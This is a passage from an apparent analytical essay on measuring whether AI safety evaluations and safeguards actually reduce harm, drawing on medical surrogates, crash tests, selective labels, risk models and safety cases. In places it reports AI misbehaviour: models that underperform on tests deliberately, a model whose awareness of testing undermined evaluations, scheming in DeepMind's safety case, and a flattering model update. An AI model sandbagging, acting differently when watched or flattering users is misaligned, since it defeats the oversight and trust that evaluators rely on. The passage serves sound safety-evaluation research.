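In other words, the whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate. For an AI safeguard, Z could be whether the developer added a filter, S the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses, and T the harm that follows. The condition fails if the filter affects harm in any way that the refusal rate doesn't capture. For example, a filter might make the model refuse every message that mentions suicide, including those from people looking for help. The refusal rate would rise, but some users would be less safe.

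The fourth condition is difficult to confirm. A small study may find no further effect of the treatment because it has too little data. Researchers also need trials that measure the true outcome to validate a surrogate, even though the surrogate is meant to make measuring that outcome unnecessary. A surrogate that works for one drug can fail for another that acts differently, so statisticians now often look across many trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome.

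### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and killed patients

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved heart attack survivors. Doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, reasonably assuming this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption. Its researchers first gave patients a drug to check that it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. The patients in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the final results for the two drugs in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1991.

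| Group | Patients | Deaths in an average of ten months | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. The third of Prentice's conditions held, because extra beats did predict death. The fourth failed, because the drugs could also trigger fatal disturbances in the heart's rhythm, an effect that the count of extra beats did not capture.

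The researchers found this because they had a placebo group and counted deaths. More data on extra heartbeats would not have revealed it. Similarly, a remedy for an AI model could improve a test score while causing harm that the test doesn't measure. The GPT-4o update that flattered users is a mild example, since people's ratings improved while the model's behaviour got worse.

### Crash-test stars and real crashes

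Stand-in measures can also work fairly well. Euro NCAP, a European safety programme, crash-tests new cars in a laboratory and awards them up to five stars. Researchers have compared these ratings with injuries on the road.

In 2002, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared cars' crash-test star ratings with injuries in two-car collisions in Sweden. Both cars go through the same crash, so comparing the injuries in one with those in the other removes much of the effect of crash severity. Cars with three or four stars had a risk of severe or fatal injury about 30 percent lower than cars with two stars or no rating. The ratings did not predict minor injuries.

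In 2010 Anders Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall repeated the comparison with newer data. The table shows how much lower the risk was in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

| Injury | Reduction in risk | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 10% | ±2.5 points |
| Serious or fatal injury | 23% | ±8 points |
| Fatal injury | 68% | ±32 points |

The stars were most informative about the injuries that matter most, though the estimate for deaths is very uncertain.

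A 2007 British study by María Seguí-Gómez and colleagues was less encouraging. It compared Euro NCAP's scores for separate parts of the body with injuries to those parts in real crashes that had been investigated in detail. It found a significant relationship only for the pelvis, thighs and knees in frontal crashes. Both this result and the Swedish ones can hold, because an overall rating can be useful even when its components are too imprecise to predict particular injuries. An AI developer could similarly find that a broad safety score predicts harm better than any of the separate tests behind it, or that some of those tests predict harm better than the broad score.

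These comparisons support the predictive claim for cars, but they don't show how many deaths the testing programme prevented, because carmakers might have built safer cars without it.

AI evaluators would find such a comparison much harder. Swedish police recorded the car models involved in thousands of collisions, whereas fraud investigators often don't know whether the fraudster used AI, let alone which version. Car designs also stay on the road long enough to build up a record, while AI models are often replaced sooner. And people who misuse AI may look for weaknesses that the evaluation missed, a problem that doesn't arise with crash tests.

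### Ranking the intermediate outcomes for AI

Without that kind of record, evaluators must choose among imperfect stand-in measures. The table ranks five candidates on two scales, closeness to harm (1 is closest) and ease of measurement (1 is easiest). The exact order on each scale is a judgement and could differ for a particular kind of harm.

| Measure | Closeness to harm | Ease of measurement | How it could improve without any reduction in harm |
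|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 1 | 4 | Victims stop reporting, or investigators overlook the role of AI |
| Uplift | 2 | 5 | The model helps novices less but helps skilled attackers as much as before |
| Misbehaviour rate in use | 3 | 3 | Common, harmless faults disappear while rare, serious ones remain |
| Blocked accounts | 4 | 2 | The developer blocks more people who would never have acted |
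| Refusal rate in tests | 5 | 1 | The model refuses the test prompts but answers the same requests in other words |

The measures closest to harm are mostly the hardest to obtain. A developer can calculate a refusal rate overnight, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 people and ended with nine successes. Published incidents are easy to count, but it is hard to get a count complete enough to compare models.

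Blocked accounts are the hardest measure to place between model behaviour and harm. They involve real people who broke the rules, which seems closer to harm than a model's faults in ordinary conversation, but their number is a poor stand-in for harm. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 could mean that the developer is catching a larger share of misusers or that there are more misusers to catch.

Different measures of one programme can support different conclusions. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave some large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. The firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number exploited did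 not change.

A firm that doubles its disclosures can halve the exploited share without stopping a single attack, so the first two figures, though impressive, don't show that attacks fell. The third figure is less impressive but closest to harm. It could still understate the benefit, because some of the flaws the firms repaired might have let attackers in months later. Even the number of exploited flaws is only a stand-in for harm, since one exploited flaw may do no damage and another may shut down a hospital.

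Evaluators can check the easier measures against the harder ones. None of the biology trials compared the same model with its safeguards on and off, so none shows how a safeguard affects uplift. The laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers. In the written trial, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards, which suggests that refusals did little to hinder them.

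A trial with three groups could directly measure how much a model's safeguards reduce uplift. One group would have the internet, the second a model with its safeguards, and the third the same model without them. Suppose 10 percent of the first group completed a harmless stand-in task, compared with 28 percent of the second and 30 percent of the third. The safeguards would have removed only a tenth of the uplift, even if the protected model had refused 99 percent of the prompts in a standard test. If 12 percent of the second group had completed the task, the safeguards would have removed nine-tenths of the uplift. A few such trials, with safeguards of different strengths, would show whether a higher refusal rate reliably goes with less uplift. If it did, developers would have a reason to rely on the refusal rate until attackers or models changed enough to require another trial.

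## Attribution: did harm fall, and did the evaluation cause it?

A developer that reduces uplift has probably made harm less likely. Claiming that an evaluation made people safer also requires showing that harm fell, and that it would have fallen less without the evaluation. The difficulties begin before a model is released.

### Models that nobody released

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, so nobody will find out how much harm it would have done to the public. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because a decision determines which outcomes people can observe. In their usual example, a court setting bail might want to know whether a risk score predicts which defendants will commit a crime before trial, but it sees that outcome only for those it releases, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains.

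*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) puts the problem in symbols. For AI, let X be a model's test result, Y the harm it does and D = 1 a decision to release it. An evaluator wants to know P(Y | X), but the data give only

P(Y | X, D = 1)

How well a test seems to predict harm can differ from how well it actually does if the people who decide which models to release know something relevant that the test results don't show. Suppose executives release a model with a bad score only when their engineers have good reasons to think the score is misleading. The released models with bad scores will then be less harmful than is usual for models with such scores, and the test will look worse at predicting harm than it is.

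Sometimes an evaluator can only give a range for the incident rate. Suppose a developer has tested 20 models, released 15 and withheld 5, and 3 of the released models led to a serious incident within a year. The rate for all 20 is 15 percent if none of the withheld models would have led to one, and 40 percent if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has the same limit when comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. If the humans saw information that is missing from the data, it can give only partial answers without further assumptions.

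Another approach uses disagreement between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their later behavior is evidence about the people the strict judge keeps in jail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when this evidence is enough, but describes the conditions for an exact answer as too strong to expect in practice. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the release of some models that Meta's would rule out, but each developer judges only its own models, whereas judges in one court may hear similar cases.

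A third idea, from the 2018 work on expert consistency, is to learn from the experts' decisions where they are very confident. That may be sensible in a hospital, but it would be circular here, because the evaluator is trying to find out whether the testers' confident judgements are right.

### Rare disasters and growing use

Even for released models, counting harm before and after testing became routine may be useless. Suppose an evaluator compares two periods of equal length. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from r₁ to r₂ events a year, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each period must last about

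T = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)² years

T is about 17 days if frauds fall from 1,000 to 500 a year, but 470 years if attacks fall from one a decade to one every two decades. The formula also assumes that events are independent and that nothing else changes, which is more believable over 17 days than over 470 years.

For common harms, growth in use is the bigger problem. Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the harm per use. If a safeguard cuts harm per use by 40 percent in a year when use doubles, total harm rises by 20 percent. Someone who looked only at the totals would think the safeguard had failed, although harm would have doubled without it.

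Dividing by use helps, but it can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a year, which lead to 1,000 frauds. The next year, students add a billion conversations about their homework. The number of frauds per conversation halves, even though the model and the fraudsters are the same. A better denominator would be the number of people inclined to commit fraud, but nobody knows that number.

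Harm can also fall for other reasons. Nutrition in Bangladesh improved partly because rice got cheaper, and fraud could fall because banks got better at stopping it. Defenders also tend to respond to the same events. After a widely reported wave of voice-cloning scams, a developer might tighten its filters in the same month that banks start delaying large transfers and newspapers warn their readers. The wave might also have ended by itself. If developers usually act after unusually bad months, the following month will tend to be better whatever they do, an effect called regression to the mean.

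### Where blocked users go

Britain began requiring steering-column locks on new cars in 1971. Pat Mayhew and colleagues reported in 1976 that new cars made up about 21 percent of stolen cars in 1969 and 5 percent in 1973. Car theft overall did not fall, because thieves took older cars instead. West Germany had required locks on both old and new cars in the early 1960s, and theft there fell sharply.

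A developer that measures only the misuse of its own model could miss misuse that has moved to open-weight models, just as a British carmaker that counted only thefts of new cars could miss a shift to stealing older ones. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the makers can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

How much this matters depends on how good the alternatives are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares major open-weight models with the first publicly available proprietary model to match each one's score on a general capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags, such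 as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index. The public version of Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. If the index is a fair guide to ability in those fields, anyone the safeguards blocked in September could download a comparable model about two months later.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure may be closer to what someone misusing a model would notice. None of these figures measures the lag in biology, which an evaluator would need for biological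 misuse.

If misusers can switch to another model, even a permanent safeguard may only delay harm. Suppose a filter would stop 10 attacks a month if misusers had no alternative, and an equally capable open-weight model is released after three months. If everyone then switches, the filter will have prevented at most 30 attacks, however long the developer keeps it. If only 40 percent switch, because the others lack the hardware or the patience, the filter will keep preventing 6 attacks a month.

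A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software. But for some skills, little delay may be left. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report of an open-weight model turning published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The report doesn't show how many attackers have switched to the model.

Measuring switching directly would require following the people a developer blocks. Developers could check how many banned accounts' payment details appear at another company within a month. This would give a minimum estimate of switching, because it would miss everyone who moved to an open-weight model. Police could identify some of those people by recording which models they find on seized computers.

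### What the records leave out

All of this depends on someone counting the harm. Three kinds of harm records exist, but none was designed to measure the effect of a safety test.

| Record | What gets in | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Events that journalists or volunteers connect with AI | Harm that nobody noticed, or where nobody suspected AI |
| Companies' misuse reports | Cases that a company detected and chose to publish | Undetected misuse, most losses to victims, and anything done with a downloaded model |
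| Legally required reports | Events serious enough to meet the legal definition | Smaller harms, however common, and harm the developer never hears about |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news coverage, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, which Stanford's AI Index reported as a 56 percent increase on 2023. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it. An entry can also cover anything from one embarrassing chatbot reply to thousands of victims.

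OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of misusers since February 2024. Such reports often describe in useful detail what the misusers were trying to do, but they rarely give the total number of attempts or the amount of damage the successful ones did. A company that improved its detection would publish more cases, and would therefore appear to have a worse misuse problem than a competitor that had stopped checking for misuse.

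California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A wave of scams that cost pensioners $10 million would not count as such a catastrophe. The requirement began only in 2026, so there are no comparable earlier reports. The European Union defines serious incidents more broadly and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them, but a developer still has to learn that its model was involved.

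### When people look harder

Software security has much better records than most areas of AI harm, but its 2026 figures show how much a change in detection can distort a count. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the organisations that assign identifiers to newly disclosed software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. People were probably finding more of the flaws that already existed, since software is unlikely to have become twice as faulty in a year.

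One response is to count only the flaws that attackers exploit, as Garrity (2026) did for VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. In the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10 percent, to 495. The share of recorded flaws that were exploited therefore fell by about a quarter, to 1.4 percent. It had peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023.

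An official who tracked only that share would report a big improvement in a half-year when known exploitation rose. The share also isn't the proportion of new flaws that attackers exploited, because the 495 include older flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2026.

The count of exploited flaws depends on detection too. It rose sharply for flaws published from 2024 onwards, which Garrity links to security firms assigning ID numbers to many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable computers as decoys. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against these decoys, but the US government's list of exploited flaws included only 12 of those 61.

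Google's researchers, who counted differently, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article about their findings. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, a rise of two-thirds. VulnCheck's figures cover a different period and include older flaws, so the two counts don't contradict each other, but attacks can appear to be barely growing or rising sharply depending on which is used.

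Garrity's most useful comparison counts only flaws exploited within 31 days, so attackers' extra time to use older flaws doesn't skew the result. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited in that time, in line with his figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The comparison can't correct for attacks that nobody detected.

The same caution applies to flaws found with AI. Garrity could confirm exploitation of only 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent, and concludes that advanced models are currently more likely to help defenders than attackers. He may be right, but many of the flaws were new, so attackers had little time to use them. The 1.3 percent figure also doesn't show how many attacks would have happened if defenders had never found the flaws.

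### Four comparisons that could work

Better designs compare outcomes under a safeguard with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that researchers who deploy AI for social purposes often treat deployment as the final step, without rigorously checking whether it helped. Safety researchers could avoid this by planning such a comparison before introducing a safeguard.

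| Design | What it compares | Main assumption | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered introduction | Users who already have a safeguard and users still waiting for it | Harm would otherwise have changed equally in both groups | Common harms to users themselves, such as emotional reliance |
| Threshold | Cases just above a cut-off and cases just below it | Nobody can control which side of the cut-off a case falls on | Common misuse, where a developer scores thousands of accounts |
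| Across developers | Changes at developers that adopt a test and at those that don't | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | Harms that investigators can trace to a particular product |
| Process tracing | The evidence about one incident and what each explanation predicts | Investigators can get the records | Rare and severe harms |

Developers already release many features in stages, so staggering the introduction of a safeguard may take little extra work. Suppose complaints about distressing conversations rise from 100 to 110 a month in regions waiting for the safeguard, and fall from 100 to 90 in regions that have it. If growth alone would have raised complaints to 110 in both groups, the safeguard's estimated effect is 20 fewer complaints a month rather than 10. The assumption of equal growth is much safer if the developer picks the order of the regions at random.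 Fraud is harder to study this way because the fraudster and the victim may live in different regions.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured a benefit of AI by studying a company that gave an AI assistant to different customer-support agents at different times. Using data on more than 5,000 agents, they estimated that the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15 percent. The same staggered design would work for a safeguard if someone recorded the harm as carefully as the company recorded solved problems.

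The best-known threshold studies come from medicine. American hospitals often give extra care to babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth. Douglas Almond and colleagues found in 2010 that babies just under that cutoff were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year than slightly heavier babies, even though lower weight is normally more dangerous. Other researchers then showed that the estimated benefit shrank considerably when they excluded babies recorded at almost exactly 1,500 grams. Staff often round weights to that figure, and babies with rounded weights may differ from the others.

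An AI developer could cause a similar problem by retraining a model until it barely passes. There are also too few models near any one cut-off for a good comparison, but a developer has many more accounts than models. If it automatically closes accounts with a risk score above 90, it could compare thousands that scored 89 with thousands that scored 91, and count later fraud reports involving their owners. The result would apply only to borderline accounts, and closing the most suspicious ones might do more good or less.

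Mosk's comparison of the American firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian ones has the same design as a comparison across developers. Its result would be misleading if attackers had become more interested in American software that year for some other reason. It also measured the effect of access to a model rather than of a safety test.

Substitution can distort comparisons between developers. Suppose one developer adopts a strict test and 20 frauds a month move from its model to a competitor's. The first developer's count falls by 20 and the competitor's rises by 20, so comparing the two changes gives an estimate of 40 frauds prevented when the test prevented none. An evaluator should therefore also check whether total fraud fell.

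For the rarest harms, researchers may only be able to compare competing explanations of a single event. On January 1, 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful acts.

An evaluator investigating whether a stricter filter would have prevented the explosion could check what else the user had read and when he obtained his materials. The conversation can't have caused any purchase he made before it. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) describes checking the order of events as a quick way to discard an explanation.

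Studying only attacks that happened would make safeguards look useless, because the ones that worked left no attack to study. Investigators also need cases where someone tried and gave up. If police arrest someone for another reason and find that he abandoned a planned attack the day after a chatbot refused to help, even that single case is valuable evidence.

### From the safeguard back to the evaluation

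Most of these designs measure what a safeguard does. If the developer would have introduced it anyway, the evaluation deserves little of the credit.

Often, an evaluation reduces harm by bringing a safeguard into use sooner. Suppose a staggered introduction shows that a filter prevents 200 frauds a month, and the engineers' plans show that they would have built it three months later without the testers' report. The evaluation then prevented 600 frauds, even if the filter stays in use for years. If an evaluator is only 70 percent confident that the report brought the work forward, and it otherwise had no effect, the best estimate is 420. If nobody would ever have built the filter without the report, the evaluation prevents 200 frauds a month for as long as the filter keeps working.

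A developer could ask engineers to write down their planned repairs, with dates, before they see the testers' report. That would make it much easier to establish whether the evaluation caused any fall in harm.

### Why contribution analysis gives no percentage

Officials who pay for evaluations want to know what share of an improvement the evaluations caused. Contribution analysis can show that an evaluation was a necessary part of what reduced harm, but it usually can't determine that share, even with more data.

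Ton and colleagues use the example of CDC, a British public body that invests in developing countries. Suppose CDC and a partner together attract private money to a project, and neither could have done so alone. Each can claim the full amount because its involvement was necessary, but equally, neither can claim any of it because its involvement was not sufficient. If both claim the full amount, a government that adds up their reports will count the money twice.

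A similar problem arises when each cause has some effect by itself. For example, testers' findings might lead to a filter in the same year that banks introduce new checks.

| Defences in place | Frauds a month |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Filter only | 90 |
| Bank checks only | 80 |
| Both | 40 |

Together, the filter and the bank checks prevent 60 frauds. The filter prevents 10 if it is added first and 40 if it is added after the bank checks, so its share is between 17 and 67 percent. The bank checks' share is between 33 and 83 percent. Averaging over the two orders would credit the filter with 25 frauds and the bank checks with 35, but that is an accounting convention. The table contains every fact about the effects of the two defences, and none of those facts determines how to split the credit.

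An evaluator's confidence that a test report contributed to a fall in fraud doesn't measure how much of the fall the report caused. After process tracing, an evaluator could be 90 percent sure that the report contributed, even if it caused only a tenth of the fall.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a plausible range for an effect. Ton and colleagues describe a study of a programme to support businesses in Ethiopia. Researchers surveyed firms to estimate how much the support had raised profits, and used case studies to check whether the programme had improved the services firms received. They then put low and high estimates into a model of the national economy, counting only the sectors where the case studies had found a clear contribution. An AI evaluator could similarly combine a trial of a filter with evidence about why the developer built it. If the filter prevented between 100 and 300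 frauds a month and the evaluation report led the developer to introduce it two to four months earlier, the evaluation prevented between 200 and 1,200 frauds.

In *Assessing the relative importance of causal factors*, John Mayne argues that questions about the relative importance of causal factors probably have no quantitative answer, and that evaluators first have to decide what "important" means. They could ask the people involved which factor had the most influence, compare how much money went into each, or ask which one removed the biggest obstacle. The answers may differ, since a test that cost very little might have revealed the one weakness everyone else had missed.

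Evaluators don't always agree on what contribution analysis can support, even without percentages. In an internal review, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that its evaluations had used the method too little or inconsistently. The group has since published guidance on using it well.

For some decisions, a well-supported contribution claim is enough. A regulator deciding whether to keep requiring a test mainly needs to know whether developers would have found and repaired the same weaknesses without it, and whether those repairs prevent enough harm to justify the cost. The regulator doesn't need to divide the credit between the testers and the engineers, because the work of both is needed.

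A minister choosing between ten more testers and ten more fraud investigators needs to know how many frauds each group would prevent from now on. Even agreement on how much of last year's improvement to credit to each group wouldn't reveal that, because the first ten testers may have found all the obvious weaknesses, leaving the next ten with much less to find.

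## Putting the links together into a case that can be checked

A regulator or release committee has to judge the whole causal chain, but the evidence covers one link at a time. The simplest way to combine the links is to estimate a probability for each and multiply the probabilities.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to commit a certain kind of fraud with a chatbot's help, and 10 percent of those attempts would end in harm if nobody tested the chatbot. That makes 100 harms a year. Testing prevents one of these harms only if the evaluation finds the weakness the fraudster relies on (probability 0.7), the developer acts on the finding (0.5), the fix works in use (0.6) and the fraudster has no substitute for the chatbot (0.4).

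100 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 8.4

Testing averts about 8 of the 100 harms, although three of the four probabilities are at least one-half. Even a test that found every weakness would avert only 12.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The second must also exclude repairs the developer would have made anyway. If the developer had already scheduled half the repairs, testing prevents only about 4 harms.

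Evaluators know much more about some of these factors than about others. The last column of the table shows how the result changes when one factor varies across its range and the others stay fixed. The ranges are also invented, except the second. It runs from 14 percent, the share of significant risks that drew an adequate public response in the Belfer study, to 56 percent, which would be the actual response rate if companies credited only a quarter of their responses.

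| Factor | Estimate | Range | How an evaluator could measure it | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluation finds the weakness | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Plant known weaknesses and count how many the testers find | 7.2 to 9.6 |
| The developer acts on the finding | 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.56 | Read the company's records, or report only a random half of minor findings | 2.4 to 9.4 |
| The remedy works in use | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Attack the released version with new prompts | 7.0 to 9.8 |
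| The person has no substitute | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Follow the people the developer blocks, which hardly anyone has done | 2.1 to 18.9 |

Testing averts fewer than one harm in 100 if every factor is at the bottom of its range, and 28 if every factor is at the top. The last factor contributes most to this spread because its highest value is nine times its lowest. A developer could spend a year establishing that its testers find exactly 70 percent of weaknesses and barely narrow the spread. A study of a few hundred blocked users that put the last factor between 0.3 and 0.5 would narrow it far more.

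Accurate averages can still give the wrong answer if two factors are correlated. Suppose the remedy stops 90 percent of the people who have no substitute, perhaps because they are novices, and 40 percent of everyone else. It still works 60 percent of the time overall, but testing now averts 12.6 harms. If the remedy stops only 30 percent of the people with no substitute and 80 percent of everyone else, the overall rate is still 60 percent, but testing averts only 4.2 harms.

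### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Quantitative risk models do the same kind of arithmetic in more detail, and their builders ask experts to estimate whatever nobody has measured. The approach comes from engineering. In 1975, American nuclear regulators published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt it to AI. They work mostly at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. For a cyberattack, their model is

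expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they choose a benchmark and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of total damage. They can then link a test score to harm, for example by concluding that a model scoring above a certain level would probably add more than $1 billion a year in damage.

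*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the estimated damage was higher with the AI models of late 2025. But human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for the number of attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

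Because experts are scarce, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists and supply the other estimates. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They say they published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

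*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. Most models assume that their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time when the steps are independent. If a single skill decides all five, it succeeds 50 percent of the time. SaferAI's researchers partly avoid this problem by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. But they don't model the possibility that an easier attack would attract more attackers.

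The risk models also cover only the scenarios that modellers chose to include, so many of them give a lower bound on risk. A low total is therefore a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because the modellers may have left out an important scenario. And if the AI system deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers don't bring out its full abilities, every estimate based on its scores will be too low.

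The worst problem is the lack of outcomes to check AI risk models against. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but the catastrophes these models describe haven't happened. Records of ordinary cybercrime help only a little, and as more attackers use AI, it will get harder to tell what they could have done without it.

Risk models are more useful for ranking options. Two models might disagree tenfold about total damage and still agree that slowing ransomware gangs at one step would help most. A rough model can also correct a misleading score. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often people make the relevant requests, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

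### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case gives the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use, whereas a risk model produces a number. The safety case starts with a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones, and supports each of those with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is relevant. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

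In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, Britain's AI Security Institute asks what developers should measure about their safeguards and what result would justify a release. Its researchers and outside colleagues worked out one answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). They imagine a developer whose chatbot could help novices cause a disaster without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the chatbot adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The table lists some of the claims this depends on.

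| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The test requests resemble what those novices would ask | Experts' judgement |
| The testers are better at evading safeguards than novices are | The developer hires skilled testers and pays them well for success |
| The chatbot behaves the same way in tests and in use | Arguments that current models can't fake good behaviour reliably |
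| The developer will correct a dangerous weakness within a month | The developer's written policy |

Laying out the argument this way makes its weak points easy to find. Two of these claims rest on experts' opinions and one on a promise. The claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as outside them was easier to defend in May 2025, when the example was published. Apollo Research has since found that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of testing made Apollo's tests less useful.

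Clymer and colleagues connect the test results to harm through time. Testers record how long they need to get each harmful answer past the safeguards. The developer adds that time to what a novice would otherwise spend, and estimates how many novices would give up. In symbols, the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The risk that the chatbot adds is R with the chatbot minus R without it.

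Suppose a novice needs 40 answers from a chatbot for a 10 percent chance of success and can use two a day. That takes 20 days if the chatbot has no safeguards, and 50 days if it has safeguards that take 30 days to evade. If 60 of 100 novices would keep going for 20 days but only 15 would keep going for 50, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 6 to 1.5. If one of the 100 would have succeeded without the chatbot, the safeguards cut the harm added by the chatbot from 5 successes to 0.5.

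The developer keeps testing after release, because someone may publish a trick that defeats all the safeguards. In one simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a trick appeared, so a one-month deadline for fixing it was short enough. That deadline would be far too long for an attack that takes only a few days.

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a helpful chatbot might encourage more people to try. A successful safety case also wouldn't show that testing reduced harm, since an untested model can be below the threshold. But evaluators can check each claim later. If the testers needed 30 days to evade the safeguards and a teenager does it in three, the case no longer holds.

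Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety assurance, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Without a record of those decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to justify what the company had already decided. The criticism applies only partly to the misuse example, because that case requires continued testing after release, but it includes almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

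### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have enough of either.

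Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing this argument, with little input from DeepMind, and report the results in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counteract a developer's natural tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

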